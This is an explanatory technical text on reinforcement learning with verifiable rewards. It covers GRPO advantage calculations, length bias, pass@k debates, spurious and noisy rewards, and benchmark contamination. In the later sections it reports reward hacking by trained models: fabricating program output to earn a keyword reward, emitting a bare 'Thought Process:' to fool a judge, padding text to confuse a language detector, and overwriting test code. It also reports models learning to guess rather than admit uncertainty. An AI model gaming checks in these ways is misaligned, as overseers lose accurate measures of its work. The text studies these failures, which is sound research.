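Training can make checking and changes of approach more common, even though the verifier scores only the final answer. Suppose both correct responses to the pencil problem paused to check the number of packs, and so did one of the six wrong ones. If all the responses are the same length, the advantages of the three that checked add up to 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58, or 2.88, so training makes checking more likely. All eight responses mention pencils, and their advantages add up to zero, so training doesn't make mentioning pencils more or less likely.

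The average effect has the same form as in the covariance theorem for learned rewards. Let $c$ be the share of responses that include a check, $a_1$ their accuracy, and $a_0$ the accuracy of the others. If we treat checking as a single choice between two options, the reward pushes the score for checking upward in proportion to

$$c\,(1-c)\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

If the policy checks its work in 20 percent of responses, and is right in 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the others, the push toward checking is 0.064. With the same accuracies, the push falls to 0.004 if the policy checks in 1 percent of responses, and to zero if it never checks. This explains why Llama needed examples of checking and backtracking before it could learn much from Countdown. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found some self-reflection in nearly all of the base models they tested,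 so reinforcement learning could strengthen a behavior those models already had.

The formula also shows that the reward favors checking only where it helps. In practice the signal is noisy, because in a group of only eight responses a habit can appear in the correct ones by luck. Pan and colleagues attribute this difficulty, known as credit assignment, to the whole reward arriving at the last token. A habit can therefore persist even if it doesn't help every time. For nearly half of the questions Liu and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than its responses to the same question without it.

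In the same way, an outcome reward can teach a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models left factual questions unanswered. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both models attempted, at 34.6 percent compared with 27.5, but its accuracy on the additional questions that only it attempted was modest. Reinforcement learning is one possible cause of the difference, and fine-tuning on a reasoning model's traces may have a similar effect. On another set of questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, and a model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's traces left 76.

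### Why wrong answers grow longer

Responses often get longer during reinforcement learning, and developers have taken this as a sign that the model is learning to reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues showed that part of this increase can come from the term $1/|y_i|$ in the GRPO formula, which divides each response's advantage among its tokens.

| Response | Advantage | Push per token, 100-token response | Push per token, 1,000-token response |
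|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 100-token wrong answer does, so the choices that made the answer long, such as starting another attempt, lose little probability. Among correct answers, each token in a short answer is reinforced more strongly than each token in a long one. Training therefore tends to make correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

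The bias also occurs in open-source implementations of PPO. The mathematical definition of PPO does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five implementations they examined. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division does no harm.

They identified a second bias: dividing by the standard deviation increases the weight of very easy and very hard problems relative to those in the middle. A group with four of eight responses correct has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a group with one of eight correct has 0.33, so the division increases the second group's weight relative to the first by a factor of about 1.5.

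Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They compared it with ordinary GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with each algorithm on competition mathematics problems. Responses grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing once the reward began to level off. On the test benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO.

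The early growth in response length still occurred with the bias corrected and accompanied better results, so at least some of it probably came from useful extra work. The later growth depended on the bias and brought little improvement. A curve of average length cannot distinguish the two, but plotting the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately and checking whether accuracy is still rising gives a better indication.

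*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that a model trained on both its correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on its correct responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected algorithm to repeat its comparison of learning from correct and wrong responses, and found the same pattern in performance. The bias may therefore matter more for the readability of traces and the compute they require than for accuracy.

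### New ability or better odds

Whatever happens to length, pass@1 usually rises, and researchers disagree about what the rise means. Yue and colleagues hold that RLVR only makes a model more reliable, since base models overtake trained ones given enough attempts. In their experiments, longer training appeared to widen the gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

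| Training | pass@1, % | pass@256, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The choice among six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, mattered little. After training, pass@1 on the test problems ranged from 23.8 to 28.1 percent and pass@256 from 67.0 to 69.7 percent. On AIME 2024, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more. Programming gave similar results, which luck is unlikely to explain because a program must pass every test.

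One possible cause is that training makes responses less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, until its output was as varied as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty didn't preserve coverage either. It left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

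They contrast this with distillation. A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. They attribute this improvement to reasoning patterns the model learned from DeepSeek-R1.

The evidence has two weak points. First, after step 150 of the 450-step run, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent on the training problems but only from 25.1 to 28.3 percent on the test problems. At 128 problems per step, the run went through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. This repetition could have caused much of the later loss of coverage, since coverage fell by only 0.8 points over the first 150 steps. Second, Yue and colleagues measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, to show that the base model could already write them, but they did this for only two problems.

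A more basic objection is that whether training adds a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts even random tokens would eventually produce a proof. Yue and colleagues accept this and argue that a few hundred attempts is a realistic limit. But suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training raises the rate to one in two. The base model's pass@256 is 2.5 percent. With 256 attempts the change looks like a new ability, and with 100,000 it looks like better odds, though the distinction doesn't matter to someone who needs the answer.

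Tu and colleagues review several replies. One is that pass@k gives the base model credit for correct answers reached by bad reasoning. When researchers required a valid chain of reasoning as well as a correct answer, the advantage of RLVR was often larger. ProRL's developers trained for much longer, used a KL penalty and periodically reset the training. They reported solutions that they could not obtain by sampling the base model, with the largest gains where the base model had been weak. Another group improved theorem proving over many attempts by giving extra reward to correct solutions that had low probability under the policy.

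The size of the gain also depends on the prompt format used to measure the starting score. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three formats. Before training, it averaged 7.9 percent on five benchmarks with the format used for DeepSeek-R1, 24.2 percent with Qwen's own format and 33.1 percent with the bare question. With a suitable set of training problems, all three reached about 40 percent. The gain was therefore about 32 points with the DeepSeek-R1 format but only about 7 with the bare question. Most of the 32 points came from recovering ability that an unfamiliar prompt had suppressed. Token cues had a similar effect, with two well-chosen tokens matching RLVR on one benchmark.

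### A controlled study of the training stages

Both sides of the dispute have had to guess what their base models learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating their own text and training small models on it from scratch. They pretrained each 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems.

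A program built each problem from a network of quantities, some of which depend on others. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. The researchers could present the same network as a story about animals in a zoo, teachers in schools or a film festival. Because they knew the correct network, they could check every step of a solution automatically. A response counted as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right, so a lucky guess was very unlikely to pass.

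In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges:

| Operations in the RLVR problems | Relation to pretraining | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Covered | Levels off early |
| 9–12 | Partly beyond | Rises substantially |
| 11–14 | Just beyond | Rises substantially |
| 17–20 | Far beyond | Levels off early |

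On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems was used for training. The base model could already solve nearly all of these test problems within 128 attempts, so only its reliability could improve. On harder problems, the outcome depended on the training range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 both within that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percent. The researchers call this training range the model's "edge of competence".

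They attribute the dispute to the choice of tasks, since researchers who found no new ability had tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while those who found new ability had used unfamiliar tasks. This explanation fits the small models well, but it is harder to confirm for Qwen because nobody outside the company knows how much of its pretraining text resembled AIME problems.

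#### What pretraining has to supply

Another experiment tested whether RLVR could help models apply a skill in an unfamiliar setting. During pretraining, the models saw problems of every difficulty in one kind of story, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in a second kind. These two-operation problems made up between 0 and 10 percent of the pretraining text. RLVR then used both kinds of story equally, with up to 20 operations per problem.

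RLVR failed to teach the second kind of story with 0 or 0.1 percent exposure. With 1 percent, it succeeded even on the hardest problems, and pass@128 improved by up to 60 percent. The model had learned the parts in one setting and longer combinations in the other, and reinforcement learning combined them. On problems with more than 10 operations, its correct solutions were also structured less like those it had seen in the first kind of story, which is some evidence that it was not simply copying.

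The amount of pretraining text needed depends on what the examples contain, so 1 percent, or 100 million tokens in this experiment, is not a general threshold. When the second kind of story appeared at every difficulty, 0.1 percent of the pretraining text was enough for substantial transfer, even if RLVR used only the first kind. When the simplest examples of the second kind made up 1 percent of the pretraining text, RLVR on the first kind alone barely helped with the second. Making the second kind about 10 percent of the RLVR problems raised pass@128 on that kind by more than 76 points.

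More pretraining on hard problems always improved the final model but reduced the gain from RLVR. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, RLVR raised pass@128 the most, by over 22 points, when the hardest pretraining problems made up 20 percent of the text. A small gain from RLVR can therefore mean that the model had already learned to solve the problems during pretraining.

#### Dividing the compute between stages

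The researchers also compared mid-training with RLVR using equal amounts of compute. RLVR is compute-intensive because the model has to generate every response before it can learn from it. In their setup, one RLVR problem with six responses of up to 2,048 tokens took as much compute as mid-training on about 20,500 tokens. Both stages concentrated on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

Spending 80 percent on mid-training and 20 percent on RLVR gave the best pass@1 on problems in that range. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split gave the best pass@1, and combining the stages beat RLVR alone by 10.8 percent. Mid-training seems to teach the familiar range efficiently, while RLVR does more to extend it. However, RLVR alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems at budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more.

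#### Rewarding the steps as well

A model can reach the right number through a wrong step, and an outcome reward will strengthen that step along with the rest. Zhang, Neubig and Yue therefore tested a mixture of two rewards:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{pv}}$$

The final-answer reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the step reward is the share of required steps that are correct. Adding the step reward improved pass@1 by 4 to 5 percent on problems with 15 to 20 operations and reduced errors in the structure of solutions. Among the mixtures, a weight of 0.8 on the step reward gave the best balance. A stricter rule, which rewarded the final answer only if every step was correct, also improved results substantially.

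Some of this gain comes from how the researchers scored the test. A response counted only if its steps were correct, so the step reward trained the model on something closer to what the test measured. The step reward also relied on a perfect record of the required steps, which developers rarely have for real problems. A trace with correct steps could still be unfaithful if the model had reached its answer some other way.

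### Evidence from larger models and longer tasks

The small models learned only synthetic arithmetic, so the claim about the edge of competence needs evidence from ordinary language models. Liu and colleagues had already found a result similar to the pretraining one in Llama-3.2-3B. RLVR raised the original model's average on five mathematics benchmarks only from 3.3 to 6.8 percent. After additional pretraining on mathematical web pages, RLVR raised the average from 6.0 to 14.8 percent. After further training on questions paired with answers, RLVR raised it from 0.1 to 20.7 percent. This last model scored lowest before RLVR and highest after it, so a low pass@1 need not mean that a base model lacks the relevant skills.

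*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint taken during pretraining, which improved both pass@1 and pass@32. SFT on the same checkpoint raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper suggests that SFT had already shown the model correct solutions to the same questions, leaving reinforcement learning to refine them. This would explain why some pipelines show sharpening and others growth, but 32 attempts are too few to settle the question. In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues on AIME problems, the trained model was still well ahead of the base model at 64 attempts but level with it at 256.

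*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) gave models up to 256 attempts at each factual recall question, where a model can hardly reason its way to an answer it has never seen. Trained models had a substantial lead at up to 64 attempts, but the lead shrank on every benchmark as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly made it easier to retrieve facts the model already held. This is probably the clearest case of training improving the odds of an answer the model could already give, since a reward of 1 or 0 can't supply a missing fact except by confirming a guess.

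The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning adds new capability comes from agents. *KARL* (2026) trained agents for knowledge tasks and measured max@k, the best score among $k$ attempts. Reinforcement learning raised max@k at every tested $k$, and the trained agents solved some prompts that had previously gone unsolved. The paper calls this direct evidence of new capability, but the base model's limit remains uncertain because a prompt that goes unsolved in a limited number of attempts may still have a small chance of success. The consistent rise does differ from the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found, and they had suggested that interaction over several turns might help a model get beyond its base.

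*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) offers a theoretical way to reconcile much of this. It treats reinforcement learning as combining skills from pretraining to perform a harder task. In the paper's model, training strengthens the skills that the task uses, while unused skills initially deteriorate only mildly. A combination can be new even if every skill in it is old, as with the small models that learned to solve 20-operation problems from two-operation examples in an unfamiliar kind of story. If no useful combination remains to be found, further training can only make existing solutions more frequent.

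On present evidence, RLVR can expand the range of problems a model solves within a practical number of attempts, but it often doesn't. For this to happen, the base model must already have the component skills, and the training problems must require combining them. *CoScale-RL* (2026) reviews methods intended to raise coverage, including training directly on pass@k, and concludes that raising coverage remains difficult without a large SFT data set.

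### Choosing the problems

Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that a model usually fails on one attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. These problems produce groups with both correct and incorrect answers and leave the model room to improve. As the model gets better, some of them become too easy and harder ones become solvable, so the developer should repeat the selection during training. The Allen Institute's filter for Olmo 3 dropped problems the model solved too often, but not those that were too hard.

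Some algorithms select samples during training. DAPO, for example, keeps sampling until it has enough groups with both right and wrong answers. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, DAPO had the highest pass@1 on the training problems by a small margin, but it needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms and did poorly at pass@256.

Easy problems are sometimes enough. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Qwen's own prompt format, grade-school problems gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. With the unfamiliar R1 format, narrow sets of problems gave worse results than broad ones. They suggest that easy problems suffice when training only has to reinforce reasoning the model already does well, while a model that starts further behind needs wider coverage.

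SFT can also leave few problems that RL can learn from. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, taught a model to diagnose faults in AI training runs. In a pilot, SFT on 1,200 example solutions raised its score on the harder test problems to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO from the base model raised it only from 0.311 to 0.314. In the full study, adding 60 steps of GRPO after SFT produced no detectable gain on familiar problems and a gain of 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample, so the samples in a group probably differed too little for GRPO to learn much from them. Sixty steps is a short run, and a longer one might have produced a larger gain.

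Developers who cannot change the training problems can sometimes change the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. One reward required an exact match with the reference answer, and two others gave partial credit for overlapping words. The exact-match reward produced the worst model with each of three random seeds, even when the test also required an exact match. This may be because partial credit can give different scores to different wrong answers, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

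If a task is much too hard for the policy, neither approach may be enough. In Verma (2026), *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to fix bugs in whole software repositories reached a point where training was stable but the model was not learning. Verma turned to on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades each token of the student's own attempts, so the student has something to learn from even when every attempt fails.

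## What happens when the reward is wrong

Rewards for correct answers are supposed to work because right answers earn more than wrong ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately weakened or removed the link between correctness and reward. They used GRPO with five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics that scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before training.

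| Reward | Response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority | it matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts some answer in a box | 13.8 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards, and OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct ones. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect nearly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data. Rewards other than the correct one changed its score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

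GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so assigning rewards by coin toss gives correct answers negative advantages as often as positive ones. The gains from random rewards therefore don't come from many of the rewarded answers happening to be right.

### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in GRPO's clipping rule. With a limit of 0.2, clipping begins when a token's probability rises from 0.10 to above 0.12 or falls below 0.08. Between those values, random positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above 0.12, the clip blocks the positive advantages but not the negative ones, so training pulls the probability back down. Below 0.08, the opposite happens and training pushes it up.

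A token that started with a probability of 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before the downward pull began. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so only the upward push can affect it. Over many updates, random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code, although the model cannot run it. Before training, 65 percent of its MATH-500 responses contained code, and those were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6 percent. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 percentage points, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

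Code can't fully explain the improvement, because when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before. Their evidence for clipping is mixed. In their main comparison, random rewards with clipping turned off did not reproduce the rise in code use or accuracy over 650 steps, but runs with other random seeds improved or declined by chance. The original version of *Spurious Rewards* left the mechanism to future work, while the 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

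In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that clipping explains why training on random rewards can raise accuracy. When they trained the same model on random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This comparison is not decisive, because the ordinary part averages out over many random rewards while a small bias can accumulate. Their training runs are stronger evidence, since accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping made the model's output less varied, but less varied output was not always more accurate.

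### Leaked test problems

Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8 percent. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama.

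Qwen completed 20 percent of AIME 2024 problems exactly, but none of the newer problems from AIME 2025 or a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that test problems were in the training data. The much smaller gains on AIME 2025 are also consistent with contamination.

Wu and colleagues tested random rewards without contamination by training Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, which eventually exceeded the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding worse answers made performance collapse.

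These problems are newer than MATH-500 and also different in kind. They are long expressions whose answers can run to ten or more decimal places, so a habit that helps with competition mathematics may not help with them. The failure of random rewards on these problems therefore supports the contamination explanation but does not rule out the others.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model by measuring perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the problems, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers suggest that Qwen was learning a shortcut from each problem to a stored answer.

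They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see where the improvement came from. Copying them at layers 18 to 20 recovered much of the accuracy, but from layer 21 the recovery dropped sharply. They infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers adapt to the new signal. Strengthening or weakening selected neurons in these layers raised or lowered the model's performance on problems they considered contaminated.

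This shows that the neurons help produce the new answers, but it is weaker evidence that the answers come from memory. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which would also include a problem it newly solved by switching to code. One of their two main test sets was Minerva, and Wu and colleagues had found that only 0.4 percent of its problems were recalled exactly.

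### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards can help a model that is already strong on the training problems. They report gains for QwQ-32B and for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, the Llama model rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, although it may be contaminated too.

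They support this with a calculation. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, correct rewards give those responses a combined advantage, before division by the standard deviation, of

$$n\left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right)$$

With 16 responses, the signal from correct rewards is 4 if half the responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards remove all of this signal on average. A strong model loses less only because it had less to learn from correct rewards. Since the average signal left is zero for strong and weak models alike, the calculation explains why random rewards do less damage to strong models but not why those models improve.

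The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the teacher model used to make their distilled Llama show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

### How much of the gain needed training

Much of the improvement may only make up for a bad starting prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments with prompt formats. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the base model's accuracy. Without the template, and always choosing its most likely token, the base model scored about as high as the models trained on spurious rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training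 should at least beat the original model with ordinary prompting.

It is still unclear how Qwen gets the extra answers right. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which simple recall of answers can't explain. But it stopped writing code when they put the problems in different stories, so it may have memorized methods along with particular wordings. Qwen also wrote Python in some responses to the partial-prompt test, so code and recall can occur together.

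Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and consider the question open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination best explains why the gains depend so heavily on older benchmarks. The experiments that forced models to write code show that a change of habit can also raise accuracy. None of this work shows that random rewards teach a model to solve a new kind of problem.

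### False positives, false negatives and the factor J

Developers don't normally reward at random, but their checkers make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong response that earns the reward, and a false negative is a correct response that doesn't. If the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses the checker accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses it rejects, then the average rewards are

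$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{correct}] = 1 - \text{FNR}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{wrong}] = \text{FPR}$$

The signal for GRPO depends on the gap between these averages:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Suppose a quarter of the responses to the pencil problem are correct. The checker rejects one correct response in five, perhaps because it can't parse "thirteen", and accepts one wrong response in ten. Then $J$ is $1 - 0.1 - 0.2$, or 0.7. Correct responses receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the overall average is 0.275. Relative to that average, a correct response gets +0.525 and a wrong one −0.175. A perfect checker would give +0.75 and −0.25, so the errors reduce both values to 70 percent of what they should be. Dividing by the standard deviation changes this factor slightly.

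If a coin toss decides the reward, both error rates are 0.5, so $J$ is zero and the model should learn nothing from the reward. This is why Qwen's improvement was surprising. If $J$ is negative, wrong responses receive more reward on average than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipping some test results at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems.

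| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The results changed direction at $J = 0$, as predicted. At the same $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. One likely reason is that each response's advantage is divided by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. In a group of eight, a response that alone earns a reward has an advantage of 2.65, but if six earn one, each has an advantage of only 0.58. A correct program is therefore reinforced much less when wrong programs also pass.

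Rad and colleagues conclude that when $J$ is positive, random errors in the reward slow learning but don't change the final accuracy. Their theory predicts this for very long training without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, it predicts that errors also lower the final accuracy. Their experiments stopped after 1,410 steps, when the runs with noisy rewards were still behind.

Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with no rewards reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for only 30 percent of the questions, although $J$ was still 0.4.

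### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The calculation of $J$ treats error rates as fixed. If an error depends on something the model writes, the model can learn to write it more often, which changes the error rate during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a perfect checker and with checkers that each made one chosen error. Before training, the model solved 20.6 percent of the problems on one attempt.

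| Checker's error | pass@1 after training, % | pass@16 after training, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 89.4 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 89.2 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 |

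Random errors in the reward lowered performance by at most 3.4 points, even at a 50 percent error rate. The "python" error left the model unable to do the task. It wrote a program, made up the program's output and gave that as the answer, rather than just adding the word to its usual solution. With "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct working, so it kept much of its skill. But nearly every response then earned a reward, so the reward gave little signal for improvement.

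Shao and colleagues had also rewarded the word "python", and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had improved on MATH-500. The difference is that its code usually accompanied correct answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a phrase, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to responses containing it. They trained Olmo-3-7B repeatedly, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular phrase. Four of these runs show how the outcome varied:

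| Phrase | Share of responses before training, % | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |

Rewarding the phrase "reason step by" taught the model to repeat its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rarer, and the model learned to solve the problems without it. Rewarding checking language did not increase its use or cause any visible harm in this run.

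False negatives can also shape the form of reasoning. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. Olmo instead got around the rule by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

A low error rate at the start of training therefore offers little protection. A checker that accepted answers on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted answers on either side, yet it produced a worse model. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step largely repaired the milder failures, but preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the model often kept the rewarded phrase but combined it with correct working.

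### How often real checkers err

Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, they reject about 7 to 14 percent of correct answers in mathematics and 42 to 65 percent in general science, but seldom accept wrong answers in mathematics. One rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4 percent false negatives on MATH-500, which gives a $J$ of about 0.90. Small differences in notation cause many of the errors. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of mathematically equivalent answers.

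Such a checker pushes the model toward particular answer formats, since it may reward "1/2" but not "0.5". It can also slow learning on problems the model already solves. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, correcting these false negatives with a small additional model raised the average score after training from 51.8 to 54.5 percent.

Unit tests tend to err the other way, because a program can pass a few tests and still contain a bug. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3 percent of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. About half of those accepted programs were actually wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the two sets of tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had almost no effect on accuracy in later evaluations, and false positives did not become more common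 during training. Even so, close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few predictable tasks.

The risk is greater if the model can alter the tests. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on traces, only 1.2 percent of which showed cheating. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began overwriting the test code within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Fine-tuning data can therefore teach a habit that a faulty reward then strengthens.

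Language models acting as judges often accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50. Some of these errors are easy to trigger. When given responses that contained no solution, only a single symbol or a stock opening for reasoning, Llama-3-70B approved an average of 80.6 percent and GPT-4o approved 14.6 percent.

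Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that rewarded phrases that normally introduce reasoning, even when no reasoning followed, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the bare phrase "Thought Process:". In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Not every judge fails this way, and some reward models reject far more correct answers than they accept wrong ones.

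Most of these rates come from fixed collections of responses, which can be as misleading for checkers as for learned reward models. The training evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

Because an outcome reward checks only the final answer, *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) counts a rewarded lucky guess as an error too. If sound reasoning always finds the right option and unsound reasoning picks one of four at random, a quarter of the unsound traces earn the reward. $J$, measured against sound reasoning, is then only 0.75. With ten options, it would be 0.9.

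## Rewards on steps, length and the visible trace

Developers can reward the individual steps of a trace to distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and they can include length in the reward if long traces are too expensive. Both rewards apply directly to the text that people read to find out how a model reached its answer.

### Labeling and scoring steps

A process reward needs a label for each step. The most direct method is to have people mark every step as right or wrong, but this takes far more work than checking final answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that solutions in two common benchmarks average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so each solution needs about 7 or 13 judgments instead of one.

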